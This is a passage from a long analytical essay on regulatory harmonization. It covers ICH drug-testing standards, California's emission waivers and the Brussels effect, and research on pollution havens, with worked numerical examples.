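| Long-term toxicity study in non-rodents | United States | At least 12 months | 9 months, or 12 for some drugs | Lowered |
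| | European Union | 6 months | 9 months, but 6 still accepted | Minimum unchanged |
| | Japan | 6 months | 9 months | Raised |
| Rodent cancer studies | All three | Two-year studies in rats and mice | From 1997, a shorter test could replace one of them; from 2022, some drugs need no two-year rat study | Lowered |
| Patients exposed before approval | All three | No common figure | 1,000 in total, 300 for six months, 100 for a year | Aligned |
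| Conduct of clinical trials | United States | Binding rules on consent and ethical review | Similar rules in a common form | Aligned |
| | European Union | National laws and a non-binding EU guideline | A common standard, later made binding | Raised |
| | Japan | Oral consent allowed | Written consent | Raised |

Regulators examined some evidence for the nine-month figure for non-rodents, although it looks like a simple compromise between six and twelve. They identified 16 cases in which they could compare results at six and twelve months. In some, the longer study found nothing new. In a number of others, harm appeared by twelve months that hadn't appeared by six, and the regulators inferred from the six- and twelve-month results that a nine-month study "would, or could" have detected it. They couldn't agree on whether the late findings mattered for patients.

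The FDA adopted the guideline but noted that twelve months might still be more appropriate for the first drug of a new kind, or for a long-term treatment approved on the basis of short trials. It also noted that six months might be enough for drugs taken only occasionally, such as migraine treatments. The European Union still accepted six-month studies because its own directive allowed them. The regions' requirements were therefore closer than before but not identical. In its anniversary publication, ICH presents the change as a reduction from twelve months to nine, which is accurate for the United States but leaves out Japan, where the requirement went up.

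In 1991, regulators agreed on six months for rodent studies and stopped requiring twelve-month studies as standard. This caused less argument because they had a scientific consensus.

### The dispute over cancer tests

ICH is hardest to defend on cancer testing. Cancers can take decades to develop, so clinical trials are too short to find them, and companies have relied on giving drugs to rodents for most of the animals' lives. Under the old rules, they used both rats and mice. *Evaluation of the carcinogenic potential of pharmaceuticals* (Monro and MacDonald, 1998) estimates that the two studies took at least three years to plan, run and interpret, and used more than 1,200 animals.

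According to the sociologists John Abraham and Rachel Ballinger, in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (2012), regulators in North America, western Europe and Japan already had the same standards by the late 1970s, so they had little to harmonize here. At ICH, industry and the European regulators proposed dropping the two-year mouse study because, they argued, mouse tumours told them little about the risk to people. The FDA refused, arguing that drugs which cause cancer in more than one species pose the greatest danger to humans, and that only tests in more than one species can identify them.

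The two sides compromised in 1997. A company could replace the two-year mouse study with a shorter test, usually about six months in genetically engineered mice. These mice have an added gene associated with cancer, or lack one that suppresses tumours, so they are already part of the way to developing cancer. In theory, a drug that causes cancer should produce tumours in them much sooner, but nobody had yet shown that the new test did this reliably.

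Industry ran the validation afterwards. Thirty companies, mostly drug firms, provided the core funding for a $35 million programme involving 55 laboratories. All nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The programme did not consult the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, which has long experience in identifying carcinogens. Six of the 21 chemicals it tested were known to cause cancer in humans. A former senior FDA scientist, one of 53 people Abraham and Ballinger interviewed, said regulators would have chosen a different set of chemicals.

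Even if the new test had detected all six human carcinogens, a good deal of doubt would have remained. A test that misses three in every ten human carcinogens would still detect all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

Abraham and Ballinger treat the emphasis on harmless chemicals as a sign that the programme served commercial interests, because companies mainly feared that the new test would flag too many drugs. This seems a little unfair. A test that flags every chemical is useless even though it catches all the carcinogens, and patients also lose out when a false positive stops a good medicine. But the programme also needed many more than six carcinogens, and letting industry choose the chemicals made the result harder to trust.

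John Abraham and Tim Reed had already concluded more broadly, in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), that ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety standards in cancer testing, and might be turning the permissive practices of the past into scientific standards for the future. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, they extended this argument to toxicology more generally, arguing that regulators and large companies used the language of innovation and progress to justify looser testing by promising patients quicker access to new drugs. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives similarly complained that Canada had been "harmonizing down".

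The regulators and their scientific advisers reply that the old tests were poor. Monro and MacDonald judged the two-species studies unreliable for predicting cancer in people. If a test gives misleading results, dropping it does patients little harm and spares hundreds of animals. ICH says the engineered-mouse test uses less than half as many mice as the two-year study, which needed at least 500.

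Abraham and Reed have good grounds for saying that ICH reduced the required testing and that industry helped decide by how much. Whether this made patients less safe depends on how many dangerous drugs the new test lets through that the old mouse study would have stopped. Regulators may have had good evidence that the old test was weak, but in 1997 they had almost none that its replacement was any better.

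In one case, however, experts tested a replacement on substances known to be harmful before ICH relaxed the rule. Japan used to require four weeks of animal dosing before early trials in people because it thought two weeks, the requirement in Europe and the United States, was too short to reveal damage to the male reproductive organs. Toxicologists from the Japanese health ministry and industry compared both durations using 24 substances, chosen to cover most known types of testicular poison. The two-week study did as well as the four-week one if it included a detailed analysis of sperm, and ICH amended its guidelines in 2000.

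### The 2022 revision

*Rationale and Roadmap for Developing Panels of Hotspot Cancer Driver Gene Mutations* reports that over the past two decades, companies most often met the FDA's requirement with a two-year rat study and a six-month study in engineered mice. Once the mouse study had become routine, attention turned to the rat study.

ICH began work on this in 2012 and promised to update the criteria "without compromising safety", according to *ICH Looking to Establish New Harmonized Guideline on Carcinogenicity Testing* (Gaffney, 2012). The idea was that shorter studies might already show whether a drug would cause tumours in rats. Taconic's *Decision Expected Waiving Risk Assessments* describes an early analysis in which a rule based on three indicators from such studies predicted with 80% accuracy that a drug would cause no tumours in the two-year rat study. The researchers estimated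 that companies could avoid 40–50% of these two-year studies at no extra risk to people. Taconic sells laboratory mice, and its page is a weak source for the claim. If the 80% figure means what it seems to, about one in five of the drugs that the rule cleared would have caused tumours in rats, so the claim of no extra risk depends on those tumours being irrelevant to humans.

This time ICH tested the idea more carefully. For eight or nine years, it collected companies' predictions of rat study results before the results were known, so regulators could compare the two. The revised guideline, completed in 2022, doesn't use the three-part rule. Companies instead weigh six kinds of evidence, including whether the drug damages genes or disturbs hormones, and may then argue that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful. Citeline's *ICH Finalizes Guide To Cutting Down On Rat Carcinogenicity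 Studies* notes that this approach applies only in some cases.

*EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (van der Laan et al., 2023) gives the number of animals used and the cost of the studies as reasons for the review. Both are honest reasons, but only the first would persuade someone who thinks that ICH puts companies first. The method was a clear improvement on that of 1997, because it tested predictions made in advance, which could turn out to be wrong. But the regulators were checking how well companies could predict the results of the rat study, whose value for predicting human cancer was already in doubt.

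### How many patients, and how to treat them

A 1994 ICH guideline covers drugs taken long term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends that companies give such a drug to at least 1,000 people before approval, with at least 300 taking it for six months and 100 for a year. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) notes that ICH gave no calculation or explanation for these figures and has not updated them since.

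A thousand patients is enough to find common side effects but not rare ones. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no case. A group of about 3,000 reduces that chance to 5%. Regulators therefore expect to learn about rare harms after a drug goes on sale, when many more people take it.

Bouwman and colleagues examined 498 new medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Of the 154 intended for long-term use in more common diseases, 129 had been studied in at least 1,000 people. Public reports showed that 54% of the 154 met the recommendation to study at least 300 patients for six months. Only 14 are known to have fallen short, and the reports didn't give the number for the other 57. Medicines for rare diseases were studied in far fewer people, with a median of 333 in total, partly because there are few patients to recruit.

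Across all the medicines, the median number of people studied fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, although ICH didn't lower its recommendation. Medicines for rare diseases and for narrowly defined groups of patients tend to come with less data, and many treat conditions serious enough to fall outside the guideline. A common rule can apply to fewer of the products that companies bring to market even if its text doesn't change.

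The best evidence that ICH raised standards is its good clinical practice rules for running trials. The first version, agreed in 1996, set out what doctors, companies and ethics committees must do to protect participants and keep reliable records. American companies already worked under similar rules. Japan changed more, because doctors there could previously obtain consent orally and its 1997 rules required written consent. Regulators must now adopt the ICH rules before joining, so standards have probably risen most in countries that had weak rules before.

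ICH finished the main text of a new version in January 2025. Companies now have to concentrate their checks on mistakes that could harm participants or spoil the results, and can do less elsewhere. According to Swissmedic, ICH added an annex in June 2026 on newer kinds of trial, including those that people join from home and those that use data from ordinary medical care. The revision is hard to classify as stricter or looser, because it removes some routine paperwork but its effect on safety depends on whether companies judge the risks well.

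### What would settle the argument

The most direct way to test Abraham and Reed's claim would be to put the same drugs, including many known to harm people, through both the old and new tests and count how many of the harmful ones each test misses. Independent scientists should choose the drugs. Doing this for cancer would be slow and use many animals, but companies ran two-year mouse studies for decades, so some of the data already exists.

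Researchers could also look at what happened to patients. If nine-month animal studies miss toxic effects that twelve-month studies would have found, some drugs approved since 1998 should have caused harm that the longer studies could have revealed. To check this, researchers would have to review safety withdrawals and new warnings one by one. Cancer would be even harder to check, because a drug that slightly raises the risk of a common cancer thirty years later may never be suspected.

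Bouwman and colleagues provide a small piece of this evidence. Of their 498 medicines, 42 had left the market. Those 42 had been studied in a median of 1,710 people before approval, compared with 947 for those still on sale, but the difference was not statistically significant. So there is no sign that smaller studies led to more withdrawals. However, the count includes drugs withdrawn for any reason, and the newer drugs, which tended to have smaller studies, have had less time for problems to emerge. The comparison can't show whether ICH's rules made drugs safer, because almost every drug in it was developed under them.

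The savings are just as uncertain. In ICH's anniversary publication, Thomas Cueni, the head of the international industry federation, credited harmonization with saving time and resources but gave no figure. Companies have surely saved something by running one stability study where they used to run three. Estimating how much would require knowing how many studies were avoided, what they would have cost, and roughly what regulators would have done without ICH. Claims of large savings without this information are unproven, as is the claim that patients have benefited through lower prices.

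Lembit Rägo, who runs an international council of medical research organisations, called in the same publication for a fund to study the effects of ICH's guidelines. He said this would move ICH from decisions based on expert opinion towards ones based on evidence. Someone so close to ICH still thought this necessary after 30 years, which suggests that belief in its benefits rests more on professional judgement than on measurement.

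### Why regulators follow rules nobody enforces

Drug testing differs from the game between two governments described earlier, in which each did better by being lax and a strict government needed to threaten its neighbour. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a study costs $2 million and a company wants to sell in the United States, Europe and Japan. The company pays $2 million if all three accept the same study, and $6 million if each wants its own version. If Japan stopped requiring the shared study in order to help its own companies, those that wanted to sell in the other two markets would save nothing, because they would still have to do it.

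A government that asks for extra tests doesn't gain much, because companies may launch their drugs there later, making its patients wait. Regulators can depart from the common rules, but they usually have little reason to.

The argument is weaker for a company that sells only at home. If its government is lax, it saves the whole $2 million, because foreign regulators never see its product. An airline that flies only domestic routes is in roughly the same position. ICH membership can still carry some prestige. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that the World Health Organization used to tie its label of "stringent regulatory authority" to ICH membership, but proposed to change this after ICH admitted more countries.

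This mechanism does not push the standard upwards, so the pressure for stricter tests has to come from somewhere other than the desire for common ones. Companies save money when regulators agree on one test, whether it is good or bad, and they save more if it is cheap. Abraham (2004), in *Pharmaceuticals, the state and the global harmonisation process*, argues that regulators had come to see their main task as keeping their national industries competitive, which would make them willing partners. The FDA's refusal to give up a second species in the cancer tests shows that competitiveness was not regulators' only concern.

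ICH's growth may also become a problem. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013) attributed ICH's success partly to its having few members, who had similar technical ability and were committed to using what they agreed. ICH has since become much larger and more varied. Even established regulators have to work to keep their rules aligned. Singh, Twomey and Baker (2018), all drug company employees, complained in *Global pharmacovigilance regulations* that rules for reporting side effects during trials were diverging again.

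### Trials in cheaper countries

Common rules also make it easier to move trials abroad. If regulators accept results from any country that follows good clinical practice, a company can run its trials where doctors cost less and patients are easier to recruit. In 2008, according to The Medicine Maker, Japan's regulator agreed for the first time to consider global trial data in all applications, provided that the safety studies included Japanese patients. In 2017, ICH adopted a guideline on trials that span several regions. The FDA also accepts foreign trials if they followed good clinical practice and it can inspect the sites when necessary.

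On paper, choosing where to run a trial is not regulatory arbitrage, because the same rules apply wherever the company collects its data. But good clinical practice governs how a trial is run, which is hard to check from a distance. A regulator can check the arithmetic in a table of results from its own office, but someone has to visit the hospital to confirm that the patients were all real and understood what they agreed to.

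Inspectors have visited very few clinical trial sites. In 2010 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 80% of the drug applications the FDA approved in the 2008 fiscal year contained data from foreign trials, and that more than half of the participants were outside the United States. The FDA had inspected 1.9% of the American sites and 0.7% of the foreign ones. These figures are old, and inspectors choose sites that look important or suspicious, so they learn more than they would from a random sample. Companies also send their own monitors. Still, if a dishonest manager faced only a 0.7% chance of inspection, and inspectors always found the fraud, the penalty would have to be more than 140 times the gain to deter him.

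The penalty for breaking the rules can be large. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at a GVK Biosciences site in Hyderabad had falsified electrocardiograms in trials of generic drugs. The practice appeared to have gone on for at least five years before the inspectors found it. The following year the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines that relied on the site's studies, though it had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients. Regulators could do this without the Indian government's help because companies needed European approval to sell the medicines in Europe.

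## How a large market exports its rules: the California and Brussels effects

A government with a large market can sometimes spread its rules without the years of negotiation that medicine regulators needed to agree on theirs. Foreign firms have to meet the rules to sell there, and some then find it cheaper to make everything to the same standard. Some also ask their own governments to adopt the rules.

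The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading up* (1995) that trade can raise product standards towards those of large, rich and strict markets, contrary to the usual fear of a race to the bottom. He called this the California effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later named the European Union's version, in which firms apply EU rules worldwide or other governments copy them, the Brussels effect.

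### California's exemption

Southern California was so smoggy in the 1950s that the state set limits on car exhaust before Congress did. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1967, it barred the states from regulating emissions from new vehicles but made an exception for California. According to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*, California writes a standard, determines that its standards as a whole protect the public at least as well as the federal ones, and asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The EPA must grant it unless the evidence supports one of three narrow grounds for refusal. The agency has granted more than 50 waivers since the 1960s, though Dow's *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (2026) puts the number at more than 100.

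Other states can't write their own emission standards, but they can adopt California's. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules in the United States, one for "federal cars" and one for "California cars". In 1991, 13 north-eastern states pledged to adopt California's new standards, according to the consultancy MJBA (2018). Their joint commission confirmed the plan in 1994, after its modelling showed that the region needed larger cuts in pollution.

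Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* counts 19 adopters of the rules, including the District of Columbia. Dow counts 16 states, some of which have adopted only part of the rules. In 2022, the states using California's current standards accounted for 40% of new US car sales. Many carmakers have built all their cars to those standards rather than make different versions for different states.

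### Why producers ask for stricter rules

The California effect depends on product rules, because exporters must redesign a product that doesn't comply or lose the market. According to Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Vogel and others expect exporters that meet a strict rule abroad to lobby their own governments to adopt it. These exporters would save money by making one product for both markets, and would gain if rivals that sell only at home had to spend money to comply.

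The exporter often can't get these savings just by selling the cleaner car at home. Advanced engines and catalytic converters need better fuel, and refineries mostly upgrade their fuel when a government requires it. Cleaner cars also cost more to build, so buyers may prefer a cheaper, dirtier local model until the law bans it.

In the best-known case, West Germany's government pressed the European Community, the EU's predecessor, for stricter car emission standards in the 1980s because the German public was worried about acid rain. German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that met its stricter rules. Raising European standards towards American ones gave them an advantage, at least for a while, over European competitors that sold fewer cars in the United States.

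Vogel titles one chapter "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. These laws pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. German environmentalists and carmakers were a similar pair. A government that wants a strict rule normally has to overcome opposition from its industry, but in this case part of the industry supported the rule.

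Foreign investors can also have an interest in stricter rules. A multinational carmaker that opens a factory in a country with weak rules will usually bring engines designed for stricter markets, because designing a separate set is expensive. Local firms can then undercut it with older technology, and a stricter rule would remove that advantage.

### The producer's choice

A firm facing a strict rule in one of its markets can comply everywhere, make two versions, or leave the strict market. Let its total output be 1. Let v be its margin on each unit before the rule, c the cost per unit of complying, m the strict market's share of its sales, and f the extra cost of running two product lines. If prices and sales stay the same, its profit is:

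- v − c if it complies everywhere
- v − cm − f if it makes two versions
- v(1 − m) if it leaves the strict market

Complying everywhere is better than leaving the strict market if the margin earned there exceeds the cost of bringing the whole output up to standard (mv > c). It is better than making two versions if a second product line costs more than giving the other customers the stricter product (f > c(1 − m)).

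Suppose v = 10, c = 3 and m = 0.4, the share of American car sales covered by California's standards in 2022. The firm earns 7 by complying everywhere and 6 by leaving the strict market, so it stays. Making two versions is more profitable than complying everywhere if f, the cost of a second product line, is below 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If f is 1, the firm earns 7.8 with two versions, so it makes both. If f is 2, it would earn only 6.8 with two versions, so it builds everything to the strict standard.

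The next table keeps f at 2 and makes the rule more expensive.

| Cost of the rule (c) | Comply everywhere | Two versions | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | Comply everywhere |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | Two versions |
| 6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | Leave |

A stricter rule can therefore spread less far than a milder one. At a cost of 3, the firm sells the safer product everywhere. At 4, it sells that product only in the strict market, and at 6 it stops selling there.

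The strict market's share matters just as much. If California had no followers and only 10% of sales, with c at 3 and f at 2, the firm would earn 7 by complying everywhere, 7.7 by making two versions and 9 by leaving. If California had 40% of sales, the firm would earn the most by complying everywhere. Each state that copied California's standards therefore made carmakers more likely to build all their cars to those standards, including cars sold in states that hadn't adopted them. In reality, few carmakers would abandon a tenth of the American market. The formula holds prices fixed, but if some carmakers left, those that remained could charge more.

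The formula also helps show which firms will lobby. A firm that complies everywhere already bears the cost on the cars it sells in the lax market, so a strict rule there would add nothing to its costs but would add 3 to its local rivals' costs. If f is 1, a firm making two versions would pay another 1.8 and save 1, losing 0.8 unless it took enough sales from its rivals to make up the difference.

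### Bradford's five conditions

Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU laws. The manufacturers needed to know the rules because they wanted to sell in Europe, even though nobody had made Japan sign an agreement.

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, and later in a book of the same name, set out when this happens. She gives five conditions:

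1. The market is large, so that leaving it is expensive. In the formula, this is a high m.
2. The government has the regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise and powers, to enforce its rules.
3. It is willing to set strict rules. If its rules were looser than other countries', firms would have to meet the others' rules anyway.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers stay where they live, while investors can shift money to another financial centre within hours.
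5. The firm's production is non-divisible, meaning that it can't separate what it does for one market from what it does for the others, or can do so only at great expense. In the formula, this is a high f.

The formula leaves out cheating, so it assumes the second condition. A strict rule that firms can safely ignore won't change what they build at home, let alone abroad. As with clinical trials, cheating can be profitable if regulators rarely catch it, unless the penalty is very large. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emission tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Most of these cars were in Europe, where emission limits also applied, but American regulators exposed the software in 2015.

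Strictness can also be hard to define, because two countries' crash tests or exhaust limits may differ without either set being tougher overall. Perkins and Neumayer note that the United States and the EU test cars over different driving cycles, and that which of them is stricter depends on the pollutant. A car built to the stricter rule for one pollutant may still fail the other jurisdiction's rule for a second. In that case a firm can't satisfy every government by meeting the rules of one.

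Bradford shows the effect in competition policy, the environment, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech. But Crum (2025) observes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that people apply the term to cases where the EU has been particularly successful. A list of successes doesn't show how many EU rules had no influence abroad. The conditions are therefore more useful for predicting which rules might spread than for estimating how many do.

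The effect is weaker for process rules. A steel mill, for example, can easily make cleaner steel for Europe and ordinary steel for everyone else. Governments need another tool for these cases, such as the EU's carbon border charge.

### When firms comply worldwide and when they don't

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and is the best-known example of the Brussels effect. According to Crum, who follows Bradford, Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards worldwide, partly because data flows are hard to divide by country.

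In April 2018, Facebook announced that it would move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent company, which put them outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Facebook said it would offer the same privacy settings everywhere. It could therefore use the same software worldwide while limiting the number of people who could bring a claim under European law. A few American newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, blocked European readers altogether when the law took effect, because Europe made up only a tiny share of their readership.

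These companies faced the same law and made all three of the choices in the formula. The cost of dividing a product depends on which part of it the rule covers. Rebuilding a database to treat Europeans differently may be expensive, but changing a contract or hiding a button is cheap. Dividing a product later can also be easy online. A car built to California's standards keeps its lower emissions when its owner moves to Texas, but an online service can quickly withdraw a European privacy setting from everyone else. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company treats data the same way everywhere, because they see its settings and promises but not how it handles the data internally.

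### When governments copy the rule

Firms that follow a large market's rule worldwide do so only while it is profitable, and firms that sell only at home may never face it, whereas a domestic law binds both. Bradford therefore separates the de facto effect, in which firms change their behaviour, from the de jure effect, in which governments change their laws.

The GDPR had both effects. It inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020. Other governments had a practical reason to follow, because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries that don't protect it well enough by European standards. A country with a similar law can receive data from the EU more easily. This is close to conditional market access and resembles the aviation audits, in that EU officials judge a foreign government's legal system.

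An older case involves chemicals. Germany, the leading buyer of India's leather goods, set environmental limits that the goods had to meet. Perkins and Neumayer relate that the Indian government responded by banning the production and import of the chemicals specified in German law. Without the ban, each tannery could in principle have used one set of chemicals for German orders and another for the rest. The ban also covered tanneries that had never exported to Germany.

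Copying can suit the country that sets the rule better than the one that adopts it. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that market access conditions lead countries to adopt European rules without giving the people affected a democratic say or considering local circumstances. ITIF, an American think tank, is hostile to much European technology regulation, but this criticism has some merit. Indian workers probably benefited from a ban on dangerous chemicals, but a small country that copies a long privacy law may not have enough trained officials to enforce it.

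Governments also copy rules for reasons unrelated to market size. Crum contrasts the Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", in which regulators facing a new problem watch one another's efforts and borrow what seems to work. Outside observers can't easily tell whether a government adopted a law because it looked sensible or because it was under pressure, and only the latter is evidence of market power.

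### What cross-country studies found

If trade spreads strict rules, countries that export to strict markets should have stricter rules than those that export elsewhere. Perkins and Neumayer tested this for car emission standards in developing countries. They scored each country from 0 (weak or no standards) to 4 (standards equivalent to Euro 4, which the EU introduced in 2005). They then calculated how strict each country's export markets were, giving more weight to markets that bought more of its cars and parts.

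One study compared countries in 2008 and also tracked changes within countries from 1993 to 2008. The second analysis is more convincing because it removes the effect of any country characteristic that stays constant. The study also accounted for income, the number of cars, the share of people living in cities, and general openness to trade and investment. Countries that exported more cars and parts to strict markets tended to have stricter standards at home. So did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries, although the investment data had many gaps and didn't show which countries the money came from.

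This supports Vogel's account but doesn't prove it. Causation could also run the other way, since tighter standards at home may enable carmakers to sell in stricter markets. ICCT (2017), a briefing from a clean-transport research organisation, describes how China and Brazil regarded emission standards as a way to make their own carmakers competitive with global ones. When China tightened its standards in December 2016, a senior official said the change would help its carmakers. Exports still matter here, but the government tightens standards to make its industry more competitive, and exporters don't need to lobby for them.

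Earlier studies had mixed results. Perkins and Neumayer cite a study of 48 countries, which found that those more open to trade had stricter limits on lead in petrol. In studies of 21 European and three other countries, however, trade between countries had at best an ambiguous effect, and formal harmonization mattered more. Most of this work measured trade in general. Perkins and Neumayer thought this was the wrong test, because exporting to a country with no standards gives a firm no reason to want them.

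Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment. They followed 108 countries for seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard if it was already common in their country's main export markets. This suggests that a standard for firms' internal procedures can spread through trade if firms can show buyers a certificate.

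But a certificate is useful only if the firm's behaviour matches it. Perkins and Neumayer point to a growing body of research showing that voluntary environmental codes made little or no difference to the performance of the firms that joined. If foreign firms buy a certificate and change nothing else, a government that wants them to bear the same costs as its own firms has gained little.

Politics may also explain some of what looks like the effect of trade. *Beyond "Trading up"* (2016), a study of European and national decisions on vehicle emissions, disputes the economic explanation and develops a political one. It concludes that governments can adopt strict rules even when the affected industry is very important to the economy. If so, some countries would have tightened their standards without encouragement from exporters. The studies make it fairly likely that selling to strict markets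 raises standards for products such as cars, but it is far less certain how much of the worldwide rise in standards this explains.

### How Congress weakened California's rules

California's influence depends on federal waivers that let it set its own car standards. The states that follow it depend on the same waivers, because they may adopt California's standards but not write their own. If California loses the waiver for a rule, the share of the American car market that the rule covers can fall from 40% to zero.

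In 2022, California adopted a rule that would end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. Under President Biden, the EPA granted waivers for this rule and two sets of truck rules. In February 2025, the Trump administration sent all three waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, but a cancellation needs only a simple majority. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the law did not apply because a waiver is an order, not a rule. Congress passed the three resolutions anyway, and President Trump signed them on 12 June 2025.

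*Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) names Toyota and General Motors among the carmakers that had lobbied for relief. The carmakers didn't yet meet the rule, and customers weren't buying enough electric cars. Their lobbying therefore doesn't contradict Vogel's account, in which firms that already meet a strict rule want others to face it too.

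The 2035 rule also differed from an exhaust limit because it set a rising quota for electric cars. A carmaker can meet an exhaust limit by designing one clean engine and fitting it to every car. To meet the quota, it has to persuade enough people in California and the states that follow it to buy electric cars, and extra ones sold in Texas don't count. The quota therefore gives a carmaker much less reason to change what it sells elsewhere.

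California sued over the repeal and issued an emergency order to keep enforcing its earlier standards. In March 2026, the federal government sued to stop this, arguing that limits on greenhouse gases are really fuel-economy rules, which by law must be uniform across the country. The Los Angeles Times article *Trump administration tries to further dissolve California's clean car rules* (2026) reports that when Trump also tried to revoke California's permission in his first term, five carmakers promised the state they would follow its rules whatever the courts decided. Those agreements expire in 2026.

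On 12 June 2026, the EPA tried to extend the repeal to older rules by sending Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009. *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (Guillén, 2026) reported that repealing them would leave carmakers with no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from exhaust pipes. California sued ten days later. On 2 September, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to stop treating the waivers as rules and to restore their previous status while the case continued.

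The administration appealed on 15 September, and on 4 November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the order. By then, the Senate had in effect run out of time to vote on the four waivers under the fast procedure. The suit over the 2025 repeal and the government's fuel-economy case were still pending. The fuel-economy case could weaken California's authority for longer, because a ruling against the state would limit what it may regulate even if it won back every waiver. Federal judges have sided with California on this question before, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

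The EU is less exposed to this kind of reversal because no legislature above it can withdraw its power to regulate its own market. Foreign governments can still press it to soften its rules, as the United States has done over EU digital laws, including the AI Act.

California's earlier standards remained in force in autumn 2026. They no longer push carmakers to cut greenhouse gas emissions further, but according to Grist they may keep carmakers from reversing the cuts they have already made. Most carmakers have not said whether they would resume working towards the 2035 rule if the courts restored it.

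## How much polluting industry moves to countries with weaker rules

A steelmaker can avoid a process rule, such as a limit on furnace smoke, by making its steel in another country, whereas California's exhaust limits apply to a car wherever it is built. Economists have tried for more than thirty years to measure how often firms move to avoid process rules. The better studies find that tighter rules move a little business abroad in most industries and a lot in a few.

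### The effect and the hypothesis

Taylor complains that researchers have sometimes confused the pollution haven effect with the pollution haven hypothesis. The effect is a measurable shift of trade or investment away from a place because its government tightened environmental rules. If the United States makes tanneries spend more on cleaning their waste water, and leather imports rise as a result, that is a pollution haven effect. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade moves polluting industry to countries with weak rules. The effect is necessary for the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the difference in rules must also outweigh differences in wages, skills, capital and raw materials.

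The hypothesis became a political issue in the early 1990s, when the United States, Canada and Mexico negotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Critics predicted environmental disaster in Mexico and disastrous job losses in the United States and Canada. In 1994 Taylor and Brian Copeland published a model with a similar outcome. When trade opens, dirty production shifts to the poorer country, pollution falls in the richer one, and total world pollution rises.

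But the two countries in that model differ only in their workers' skills, which leads to different incomes and rules. Real polluting industries, such as steel, chemicals and paper, also need a lot of capital, which rich countries have. Freer trade could therefore shift these industries towards the country with stricter rules. The evidence supports the pollution haven effect fairly well, but the pollution haven hypothesis much less.

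### Why early studies found little

Most early researchers compared countries or industries at a single point in time and usually found that weak rules did not go with more polluting industry. One reason is that places with weak rules often have corrupt officials, who deter investors. Another is that heavily industrial regions have the most pollution, which gives their governments the most reason to be strict.

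*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) shows that comparing industries with one another can be misleading. In the years studied, the United States tended to buy goods from Mexico that were cheap to make cleanly, and goods from Canada that were expensive to make cleanly. Someone comparing industries would conclude that American rules had pushed business towards Canada and had no effect on trade with Mexico. Levinson and Taylor instead looked at how each industry changed over time, and found that net imports (imports minus exports) from both countries grew faster in industries whose pollution costs rose faster.

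The usual measure of strictness is also flawed, because it can fall when rules get stricter. Researchers often use an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of its value added, which is roughly its sales minus the materials it buys. Suppose an industry has two plants, each with value added of $100 million. The clean one spends $2 million on pollution control and the dirty one $10 million, an average of 6%. A new rule raises these costs to $3 million and $15 million, so the dirty plant closes and imports rise. The measured cost then falls to 3%, because only the clean plant is left in the survey.

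Many economists offered a simpler explanation, that pollution control costs too little to matter. It averaged 1.38% of value added in American manufacturing, and a difference that small is easy to miss beside the gap between American and Mexican wages. But this can't fully explain the results, because a small cost should produce a small effect, and some of the early studies found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters.

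### What rising costs did to American imports

Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, when the average industry's spending on pollution control roughly doubled as a share of value added. They compared each industry with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything constant, such as dependence on a nearby mine. Because dirty plants that close or move abroad drop out of the cost data, they also estimated regulatory pressure from geography. If an industry operates mainly in states where incomes are rising or where other industries pollute heavily, its pollution-control costs should change for reasons unrelated to its own trade.

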